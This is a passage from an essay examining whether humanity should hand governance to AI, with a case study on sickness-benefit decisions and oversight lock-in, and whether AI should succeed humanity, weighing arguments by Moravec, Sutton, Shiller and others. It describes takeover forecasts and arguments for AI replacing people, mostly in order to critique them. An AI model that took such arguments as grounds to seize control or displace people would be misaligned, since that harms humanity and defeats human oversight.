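Many people value self-determination for its own sake. If its only value is that people who can remove bad rulers tend to get better ones, there would be no reason to object to a ruler that never made mistakes. But Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, said he would rather see his country run like hell by Filipinos than like heaven by Americans. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A fully aligned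 AI that knew people felt this way might let them govern themselves, but they would be doing so only with its permission.

Consent is also hard to obtain for a permanent arrangement. Suppose 60 per cent of the world's voters approved a handover. The other 40 per cent would live under it anyway, and people born later would never have a say. Ordinary elections avoid this problem because the losers can try again in a few years. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom once to give up all later use of it.

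Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, doubts that an AI could be aligned with humanity. Even one person has conflicting wishes, and billions of people want incompatible things, so a permanent settlement would create permanent losers. He concludes that nobody should trust a single power with authority over everyone, and states for the record that he does not consent. His argument is more convincing against one ruler than against all delegation, since courts and parliaments also settle conflicts in ways that leave some people unhappy, but they can't make their decisions permanent.

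### The dispute at the AI companies

The heads of AI companies took up the argument in November 2026. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. She attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also cited a presentation slide, made public through a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

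Mills quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

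Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He compared government by AI with autocracy, which would also be wrong even if it were more efficient. He opposes AI that governs society, but he distinguished it from AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating such tasks was often desirable and could save many lives.

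But he did not want to automate every task. He said that companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI that would destroy jobs too quickly, and that people should limit AI's role in developing more powerful AI. According to a Chinese account of his post, 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), he also said that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand and control what matters to them.

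Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a conference that month. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also said people should not accept one. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He had a point, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents that take over more and more work. The three men's stated positions are very similar, and a company can benefit from suggesting that its competitor wants machines to rule.

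Not everyone believed Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. He also doubts that the company fully approved the slide, which Mowshowitz dates to 2023.

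The remark about life-critical cases fits Amodei's distinction, because a self-driving car completes a task and does not govern anyone. The passage about distributing resources fits badly, because whom an economy should reward is one of the main things governments argue about. Amodei presented that passage as one possible future and not as a plan, so it does not show that he favours handover, but readers might still ask him where he draws the distinction.

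Nobody has measured how many people favour handover. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community does, with a higher share inside the AI companies. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that some people who expect it do not think it is good. Both accounts are personal impressions of a small community, and Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic.

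Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that people who build machines to replace humans cannot claim to be acting democratically, because no one voted for this. Voters never approved the car or the internet in advance either, but their governments regulated both later. His argument is stronger if AI could leave voters too weak to regulate it.

### Who decides a benefit claim?

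Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to a cancer drug or a constitution, but harder to apply to government decisions about who receives sickness benefit. This is because each decision is a small task, but millions of them together are a large part of how a state treats its citizens.

Suppose an AI system reads each claim, checks the medical records and decides whether to pay. Parliament has said that people too ill to work should receive the benefit, so people seem to have set the aim. But the evidence is often unclear, and the system has to decide how sure it must be. If *p* is the probability that a claim is valid, and wrongly refusing a sick person is *k* times as bad as wrongly paying a healthy one, it should pay whenever

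*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 4, the system pays anyone who is more than 20 per cent likely to be ill enough, but if *k* is a quarter, the likelihood must be more than 80 per cent. Thousands of sick people could lose their income because of the value of *k*. If parliament chooses that value after a debate, the AI is completing a task. But if the law doesn't specify it and the system settles on one during training, the AI is making policy, even though it handles each claim in the same way.

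Somebody also has to understand the results. In the late 2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme checked whether people had claimed too much in benefits by spreading their annual income evenly across the year. A woman who earned $26,000 in the first six months and correctly claimed benefits in the next six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while she was claiming. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people before it abandoned the method. Lawyers and journalists could work out what was wrong because the method was only arithmetic. An AI that weighed thousands of details in each claim could make a similar mistake that nobody could find.

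Clear explanations from the system with every decision might not help. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that agencies may use AI for "scrutability theater", producing better-looking justifications for what they would have done anyway. One way to check an explanation is to use it to predict other decisions. If the system's stated reason for refusing a claim is that the claimant can walk half a mile, her adviser can submit the same claim with a shorter distance and see whether the decision changes.

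Claimants also need a way to get a decision reversed. An appeal to a second AI trained on the same past cases may repeat the first one's mistakes. An appeal to a human reviewer works only if the reviewer has time to read the file and won't be fired for disagreeing with the AI too often. Ministers also need a way to end the whole arrangement, and they may still have the legal power to do so long after it has become impractical.

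Suppose the office makes two million decisions a year and employs 2,000 caseworkers, who can each make a thousand. After adopting AI, it keeps 100 of them to hear appeals. Ten years later, a minister discovers that the system treats people with mental illness unfairly and wants to switch it off. The remaining caseworkers can decide only 100,000 claims a year, or 5 per cent of the total. The minister will probably leave the unfair system running, because switching it off would leave most claimants without a decision while the office hires and trains 1,900 people.

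A company that supplies the system would know this when it set its price. Mullins (2026) argues in *From Customer to Hostage* that the American government already depends too heavily on technology suppliers because it buys software the way it buys pencils or office furniture, and keeps too little expertise of its own.

The office could avoid the trap by keeping 500 caseworkers and giving them a random quarter of the claims. They would stay in practice, and the office could compare their decisions with the AI's. If each caseworker costs $80,000 a year, this would cost $40 million a year, $32 million more than keeping only 100. The office would still save three quarters of what it used to spend on caseworkers. Amodei's principle that people should not trade self-determination for efficiency seems to require this kind of spending, but a finance ministry would be tempted to cut it every year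 that nothing went wrong.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is real, but it depends less on how much of the task the AI does than on what the people around it can still do. The same software could be completing a task in its first year and governing in its tenth, without anyone voting for or announcing the change. This could happen even if Amodei and his critics are all sincere.

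### Is there a stable alternative?

A benefits office can keep spare caseworkers because no rival will put it out of business, but armies have less freedom. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and said that the institutions needed to put well-known ethical principles into practice are missing. His rule would be hardest to keep for the use of force, because a soldier who has to approve every shot could lose to a machine that fires without waiting for approval. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

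AI companies face similar pressure. Writing software is one of Amodei's examples of a task, but it is also how companies build the next AI. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, which the company says speeds up development of its next model. If a company has people check each step, a competitor that checks less may get ahead. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon said that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations that put more of themselves into the machine have tended to succeed.

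Mowshowitz therefore challenges everyone who rejects handover to say what they would do instead. He thinks the leaders of AI companies know that people do not want handover, but have no better plan for superintelligent AI and hope to work something out later, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks the alternatives he has seen, other than not building such AI, are either worse or would soon fail.

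The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed an alternative in which trustworthy AI monitors other AI and stops dangerous systems from becoming powerful enough to threaten the world. Barak admits that people will lose control on the present course. As Mowshowitz points out, the proposal would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, more modestly suggests that companies report to governments how much of their AI development they have automated. This would not stop a handover, but it would make it harder for one to happen unnoticed outside the companies.

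Mowshowitz is right that these proposals fall well short of a plan, but a handover would not be stable either unless rival countries agreed on it. If the United States and China each gave power to their own AI, the rivalry would continue between the two systems, along with the pressure to take risks to get ahead. Alexander's "God" avoids this only if there is just one. Governments that could not agree to slow down would have to agree on whose AI should govern them all, which is much harder.

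## Would it be acceptable for AI to take humanity's place?

Successionists defend a future with no people, or very few. This differs from a future in which an AI governs every country, because people would still be alive under its rule.

Someone can predict that AI will take humanity's place without liking it, as a doctor can predict a patient's death. Accepting it means thinking it would be no great loss. A few people also want it to happen and think others should help bring it about. Defenders of this succession often move from predicting it to welcoming it without distinguishing the two.

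### Who has defended succession

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* (Blair) explains that the book plots the growth of computing power and estimates the power of the human brain. Moravec expected machines to overtake people and described a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not think of this as oblivion. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes him writing in 1987 that people could take pride when such machines called themselves our descendants.

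Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot* predicts that robots will make more and more decisions for themselves, slowly develop purposes of their own, and become indispensable. In an interview archived by Elon University, he said that intelligent machines in space would eventually want to use the Earth, and that humanity would not last long after that. He believed the takeover would be "swift and painless". Even if it were, it would be odd to feel proud of descendants who killed us.

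In 2025, Rich Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or people augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. The last premise is the most doubtful because the most intelligent people seldom run countries, though a much wider gap in intelligence might matter more.

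Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that any change should be voluntary. But if succession is inevitable, it will happen even if people object. He also encouraged people to think positively about it, calling the arrival of designed minds the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. The summary of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI* recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects an "unalloyed good".

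Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard AI as their offspring. But a successor's character matters more than its ancestry. As Patel replied, the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were relatives.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research company Emerj, defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should gladly let it determine the future of life. He thinks it should be conscious and able to keep developing new powers, and he opposes a careless race because it might produce a successor with neither quality. Shapiro (2026), who used to believe something similar, objects in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that being superior would not entitle machines to take over the cosmos. People already protect many less intelligent animals.

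Elon Musk has gradually changed his tone. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. By April 2025 he thought humanity increasingly appeared to be one. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

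*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus took Elon Musk's post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post does call the outcome a success, but it doesn't say what should happen to people. IBTimes UK (2026), in its report on the post, notes that Musk still has concerns about AI safety.

Ginevra Davis defended the bootloader idea much more fully in *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026). She argues that computer chips do not form by themselves, but carbon compounds in warm water can give rise to life, so carbon-based minds had to come first and build the digital ones. Davis suggests that building them may be the meaning of human life, though she does not claim to know whether people will survive it.

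### Four different endings

"Taking humanity's place" can refer to at least four outcomes, and each requires a different justification.

| Outcome | People alive now | Humans in the long run | What a defender has to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Die against their will | None | Overriding people's claim to go on living |
| Voluntary dying out | Live out their lives | None | Ending humanity for the sake of beings who do not exist yet |
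| Gradual transformation | Change themselves if they wish | Perhaps none | Regarding what they become as a continuation of them |
| Coexistence | Go on living | Some | Sharing resources and power with machines |

Moravec described more than one of these outcomes. Besides the swift takeover, he suggested in the interview archived at Elon University that people could change themselves and also build "robot children" better suited to modern conditions. A reader can like the idea of robot children without finding it acceptable for them to kill people.

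Hardly any moral theory supports the first outcome. If better lives for new beings could justify killing existing ones, a hospital could justify killing an unhappy patient and spending the money saved on raising a happier child. Even a strict utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, would normally oppose such killing because of the fear it would cause. Serious defenders of replacement therefore need an argument that doesn't require killing people who are already alive.

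### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller offered one in 2017. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble human minds in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human flaws such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy, so artificial creatures could have much better lives.
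3. Land, energy and effort are limited, and would do more good if they supported artificial creatures instead of humans.
4. If people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people alive at the time.

He concludes that once all this is possible, people should engineer their own extinction and devote the resources to artificial creatures. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or have artificial children, and anyone who wanted natural children could have them. He calls extinction "the good and decent thing" for humanity to do, but does not say whether it is a duty.

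Most of his defence concerns premise 4. Suppose a country burns cheap coal for a century and makes the climate much hotter. The policy also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries everyone alive may owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to name anyone the policy made worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the policy is wrong, which suggests we should care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be.

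Shiller then argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse-off future for a small gain, it must be good to choose a better-off future at a small sacrifice. He adds that almost every large policy has both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, people could hardly do anything.

This is a good reason to count benefits to future generations, but it doesn't mean people have to aim for the best possible generations. Shiller compares his view with Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child who can expect the best life. Suppose a couple could have a slightly happier child by using sperm from an unusually cheerful stranger. Few people would think the couple ought to do so. If parents are allowed to prefer a child of their own, humanity may be allowed a similar preference.

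Shiller considers several other objections. One is that people could improve themselves instead, but he expects building good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that did not evolve to be repaired. Another is that struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures the ideal amount of imperfection, which humans are unlikely to have ended up with by luck.

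A third objection is that a world with humans in it is more diverse. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that a small number of humans could remain. The second point weakens his case for extinction, because a million people would need only about one eight-thousandth of the resources that eight billion need. Nearly all the resources would therefore be available without extinction. Artificial creatures might also live on the Moon or in orbit, where they would not compete with people for farmland. Premise 3 therefore supports a smaller human population much better than it supports extinction.

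### Would the successors feel anything?

If artificial minds have no experiences, replacing people with them would remove everything that makes Shiller's future worth having. Nick Bostrom has compared a civilisation without conscious beings to "a Disneyland without children".

Shiller assumes that conscious machines are possible and gives only a short argument for this. If engineers could copy what neurons do, they could build a creature that behaves as people do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that it also has experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers has developed a stronger version. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that send the same signals, and she goes on describing the red of a tomato as before. Chalmers thinks it implausible that her experience would be fading, because she would then be badly wrong about her own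 mind even though nothing in her reasoning had changed.

Some researchers reject this conclusion. According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect each other, not on what program it runs. An ordinary digital computer would then have almost no consciousness, even if it simulated a whole brain perfectly. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a brain does not make a computer conscious, just as simulating a storm does not make anybody wet.

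Even if Chalmers is right, his argument applies only to machines organised like a brain. Today's language models are organised quite differently. They also learned from human writing, so their output might describe feelings whether or not they have any. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues drew up a list of signs of consciousness from leading scientific theories. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. AI has changed a great deal since then, but nobody has settled which theory is true.

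Someone who cares about the total value of the future has a strong reason to keep humans around at least until we know whether the machines replacing them would be conscious. Suppose a successionist thinks a conscious machine's life would be worth ten human lives, and that there is a one in five chance the machine is conscious. On average its life is worth two human lives, which seems to favour replacement. But if people disappear and the machines feel nothing, nobody will be left to notice the mistake. Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed applies here too.

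Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine is conscious. But he warns that someone who rejects replacement only for this reason may have to reconsider if science makes progress.

### What dying out would cost

Premise 5 requires the end of humanity to be fairly painless for those who live through it. Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) gives reasons to doubt this. Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a natural old age but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody can have children any more.

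In both cases nobody dies early, but Scheffler thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist might see no point in starting cancer research that would take fifty years. He concludes that people depend, more than they realise, on the survival of strangers they will never meet. He calls the survival of others after one's own death the "afterlife".

Shiller replies that the last humans would have the company of each other and of their artificial progeny. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, uses Scheffler's idea to support creating such beings. If a collective afterlife gives our lives meaning, human-like machines that outlive us could help to provide one. This may work for a mathematician, whose theorems a machine could use, but it works less well for the cancer researcher, since machines do not get cancer, or for a Welsh speaker who hopes that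 families will still speak Welsh at home. Danaher's argument is also a reason to have artificial offspring, but people could do that and still have biological children.

Voluntary extinction would also be hard to achieve. If every generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But suppose 1 per cent of people disagree and double their numbers each generation, while everyone else halves theirs. If children follow their parents' example, the dissenters number about 1.3 billion after four generations, and the others about 500 million. Humanity would die out only if practically everyone agreed for centuries, or if somebody forced the dissenters to stop having children, which Shiller rules out.

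Scheffler argued in a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), that people care about the future partly because they love humanity, and that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. For example, someone who would exchange an old friend for a more amusing one does not value the friend much. Shiller understands this attachment to humanity but compares it to bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

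### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

Bernard Williams answered that comparison in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He agreed that humans are not important to the universe, because nothing is. But he saw no mistake in caring about humans, since their lives matter to other humans whether or not they matter to the universe. Sutton asks us to "take the point of view of the universe", a phrase that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick also used, but Williams would say that the universe has no point of view.

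He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who arrive on Earth and conclude, after careful study, that the world would be better without humans. He thought that a human who agreed to help them because their calculations were correct would have misunderstood the situation, and that the question left to ask is "Which side are you on?"

Successionists can reply that a slaveholder could have asked the same thing. Williams answers in part that racists usually rely on false claims about the people they exclude, such as that those people are less intelligent or feel less pain. Someone who rescues a drowning stranger because "he's a human being" need not believe anything false about other species.

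This answer is a persuasive defence of loyalty, but loyalty has limits. If conscious machines already existed, "they are not human" would be as poor an excuse for torturing them as it is for torturing dogs. Williams's argument is stronger against creating successors, because a machine that is never built is not wronged, unlike the slaves, who were real people with lives of their own.

Scott Alexander tried to find a middle position in "Should the Future Be Human?" (2024). He began with a quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for worrying that AI might replace people. Alexander could imagine caring about artificial successors if they were conscious, lived as individuals and had something like art, science or curiosity. But he did not think it safe to assume that AI would have these qualities just because it was intelligent.

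Alexander then imagined an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and settle the solar system. Even if the aliens were conscious individuals who loved art and philosophy, he thought humans would be entitled to fight back. A utilitarian could answer that we admire resistance because it usually deters the next invader, a reason that would not apply to a single, final takeover. But that answer makes it hard to explain why a victim may resist a murderer who will never have another chance to kill. Resisting replacement is also easier to justify with AI than with aliens, since people could prevent it by not building the AI, without having to fight.

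Davis tries to avoid the choice between humans and machines with a kind of bet. If something in the universe really is good, she argues, a superintelligence should be able to discover it, perhaps better than we can. If nothing is, we lose nothing by building one. This leaves out Williams's view that things matter because people and other creatures care about them. If Williams is right, a machine could fail to care and destroy a great deal that matters. Even if a superintelligence did discover what is good, it might not act on that knowledge, just as many people break promises they know they ought to keep.

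### Changing into something else

Advanced AI attracts some people because they could become more like it. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) defines transhumanism as a movement to transform the human organism radically through technology, with the aim of becoming "posthuman". In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) expected people to replace worn-out body parts, then add to their brains, and eventually replace their brains entirely.

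In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that the term "successionism" covers only people who want independent machines to displace humanity. It leaves out many others in Silicon Valley who reject that goal but want humans to turn into digital beings, who would then run the world. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" because biological humans could disappear either way.

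One example in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) is Sam Altman, who has said that people need to merge with machines to survive and has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Another is the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated for a long time when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. He said yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

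Torres distinguishes creating a posthuman species from letting it replace humanity. People who accept only the first hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this view implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

Transhumanists have long answered such worries by appealing to choice. The Transhumanist Declaration, first drafted in 1998, supports the wellbeing of humans and any future artificial minds, and favors letting individuals decide for themselves whether to use enhancements. In "In Defence of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), Bostrom argued that humans and posthumans could both have dignity and live under the same laws. On this view, a person who grows wiser and healthier over three centuries has not ceased to exist, any more than a child does by growing up. Shapiro adds that many people might use superintelligence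 to become healthier and more beautiful humans, and not want to give up the human form.

Torres is right that the word "successionism" can mislead, and that a voluntary change can stop being voluntary. If enhanced people get all the good jobs, parents may feel they have to enhance their children. But Torres sometimes treats a likely result as an aim. Dario Amodei, for example, wrote that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres accepts that Amodei would probably never say in public that humans should die out. Torres's conclusion that they would die out is an inference from what posthumans could be expected to do.

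That expectation is also uncertain. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's energy, so a civilisation spread across the solar system could leave the planet to humans while giving up very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, points out that a small sacrifice does not guarantee generosity, since billionaires do not give a stranger $77 just because they would never miss it. Whether humans kept the Earth would depend on what the posthumans cared about and who could enforce an agreement with them.

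Another problem is that transformation may turn out to be replacement. Suppose a machine scans a man's brain and starts a digital copy while he is still sitting in the chair. The copy may remember his childhood, but the man can see that it is somebody else, and he would not agree to be shot just because the copy would live on. If the scan itself destroys his brain, it is unclear why he should feel any better about it. Replacing neurons gradually, as in Chalmers's example, avoids having two of him at once. So a transhumanist who hopes to survive has good reason to care about the method, while a successionist like Shiller would be satisfied with either method.

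### Whether succession needs technology to have goals

Shiller's argument depends on what makes lives good and what people owe to future generations, so it would be no stronger or weaker if technology had no direction and people had invented AI by accident. Sutton's prediction does need technology to have a direction, but competition between people who cannot agree could provide one. Faggella claims that life's continuing development of new powers is valuable for its own sake, and he could hold this view even if nature tended towards simplicity.

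Davis's argument comes closest to requiring evolution to have a goal. She writes of an evolutionary "need" to create digital superintelligence, and compares humanity's purpose to that of a finch's beak, which she says exists because finches needed to crack nuts. The comparison fails on Millikan's account, in which a trait's function depends on what earlier versions of it were selected for doing. Earlier beaks cracked nuts, but no earlier humans built a superintelligence, so evolution could not have selected humans for doing so.

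Davis recognizes that a purpose would not be enough. She recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people discover that aliens bred them for food. They would know their purpose, but would hardly accept being eaten as the meaning of their lives. She therefore adds that the superintelligence has to be good, worth creating for its own sake. If it were, that would be a reason to build it whether or not evolution had needed anything, and Davis says this is the least certain part of her case.
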